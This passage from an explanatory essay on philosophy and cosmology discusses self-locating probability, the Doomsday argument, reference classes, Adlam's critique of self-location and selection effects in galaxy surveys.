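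No such principle holds for time, because the universe changes. Galaxies began as gas, which they gradually turn into stars. If a galaxy's gas lasted 100 billion years, its average gas content over 10 trillion years would be at most 1 per cent of the original amount, and over an endless future the average would be zero. By that standard, every period in which stars form is untypical. Galaxies will also eventually lose their stars, and future civilisations might alter them in unpredictable ways. Ćirković and Balbi think that "typical" has a meaning only within a stated period, such as the lifetime of the Sun, and they do not conclude that we live at a special time.

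The objection is strong against claims about typical moments in cosmic history but weaker against the Doomsday argument, which averages over people instead of time. If the total number of people is finite, their average place in the order of births is well defined, even though nobody knows what it is.

The Doomsday argument, however, depends on who is included in the reference class. If the class contained only people born before 2100, the number born later would not affect the chance of being any particular member, and the shift would disappear. If it contained every species of the genus *Homo*, the argument would concern the future of the genus. SSA does not specify which class is right, and philosophers have not reached a consensus.

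Brewer and colleagues argue that the difficulty is only apparent. In their example, Alice was born in Wales but has never learned the population of any country. Her birthplace is some evidence that Wales is large. If she starts by treating every division of people between Wales and the United States as equally likely, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales is larger from 1/2 to 3/4. This is consistent with an analysis that compares the whole United Kingdom with North America, even though the total population is different. The Welsh share of the larger total is the United Kingdom's share multiplied by the Welsh share of the United Kingdom, and Alice's birthplace supports higher values of both.

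This reasoning works if the reference class is at least as large as the population in question. On this account, a class that stops at 2100 is too small for a question about all humans, so it can't legitimately be used to avoid the Doomsday shift. The arguments given for this requirement are intuitive, and the formal theory is left for later. Someone who doubts that future people belong in the same reference class as living people may not be persuaded.

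### Against self-location

The most sweeping criticism is that nothing in reason or evidence fixes the probability of being one observer rather than another. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about which observer one is from uncertainty that is only superficially about self-location. For example, a person who wakes without an alarm does not know what time it is, but this uncertainty is of the second kind because a biological process determined when they woke, and anybody could study that process to estimate the probabilities.

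Pure self-locating uncertainty arises when you know all the facts about the world except which person in it you are. If somebody makes an exact duplicate of you, and both of you have the same experiences, you may wonder whether you are the original. No process placed you in one body rather than the other, so you lack the usual reason for assigning equal probabilities, which is that the process treats the possibilities alike.

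Defenders of equal probabilities often argue that a group wins the most if everyone in it bets according to SSA. Adlam replies that this assumes people care equally about everyone's winnings. She imagines five copies of a person, numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, who are unconscious for a year and fed in proportion to their numbers. Each then bets on which number they have. Betting on 1 produces the most winners. But if the copies care about winnings in proportion to body mass, and the copy numbered 10 is more than twice as heavy as each copy numbered 1, they should all bet on 10. The "correct" probabilities therefore depend on what the copies value, and no experiment could show that one set of values is right.

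The philosopher David Builes defends equal probabilities by pointing out that if you think you are more likely to be the original, your duplicate will think so too, on the same evidence. Adlam answers that this disagreement is a problem only if there is one correct probability. Brewer and colleagues also defend equal probabilities, arguing that such probabilities can express ignorance without describing a physical lottery. A game-show contestant can give each of three doors a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize without believing that anyone chose the door at random. Adlam could respond that somebody did put the prize behind a door, so there is at least a process to be ignorant about.

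A stronger reply comes from cosmology. If the universe is infinite, almost any observation will occur somewhere, if only because random motions of matter occasionally produce a brain with false memories. Bostrom compares a theory that the microwave background is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero with a theory that it is 3.1 degrees. In an infinite universe, somebody will measure 2.7 under either theory. To count our measurement of 2.7 as evidence for the first theory, we have to treat ourselves as typical observers and say that most observers would measure 2.7 if that theory were true, but very few would if the second were. Anyone who rejects all such reasoning has to explain how observations can test theories of a very large universe.

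Adlam accepts that her view rules out using pure self-locating probabilities to test theories. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) extends a similar doubt to anthropic arguments in general, arguing that the physical world alone does not determine such probabilities and that added principles end up as unsupported assumptions. The difficulty about infinite universes makes the critics' position harder to accept, but does not show that it is wrong.

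Adlam's application of her view to the Doomsday argument is also less secure than her argument about duplicates. She defines pure self-locating uncertainty as requiring observers with identical experiences, and people born in different centuries have very different experiences. She assumes without argument that the Doomsday probabilities are pure. If they are not, we can instead ask the ordinary question of how likely it is that a person with a given life history exists at a given place in the order of births. That probability need not depend on how many people are born later, so the Doomsday shift would still lack support, but for a different reason.

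### When a detection function is enough

Most false centres can be explained without settling these disputes. Under Bostrom's test, ordinary selection effects include fog, the brightness limit that produces a false shell of galaxies, and the dust that distorted Kapteyn's map. An astronomer who knows the detection function can predict their effects without any theory of observers. Explaining the apparent centre produced by expansion requires neither a detection function nor an anthropic rule.

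A less obvious case is the clustering of galaxies around observers, which occurs because observers live in galaxies. It needs no special theory. Pan and Zhang use ordinary conditional probability, asking how many other galaxies should be nearby given that there is one here. They note that even an observer placed at random in the universe would reach the same conclusions about our sample.

If the density really does fall or rise with distance from us, we need a rule about observers to judge how surprising our position is.

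| Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|
| Could limited sight make objects seem to thin out around us? | The detection function |
| Are there more galaxies near us than near a random point? | The clustering of galaxies, ξ(r) |
| How unlikely is it that we are near the middle of a real cluster or void? | A rule for where observers are, such as Carter's |
| Does our existence favour a universe with more observers? | A position on SIA |

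Astronomers can often answer the third question without deciding whether they are random members of a class of observers. The Earth formed through physical processes, so they can estimate how often planets form near the centre of a cluster. In Adlam's terms, the uncertainty is only superficially about self-location. SSA becomes harder to avoid if the universe is so large that it contains exact copies of us, some near the centre of a cluster and others far from it.
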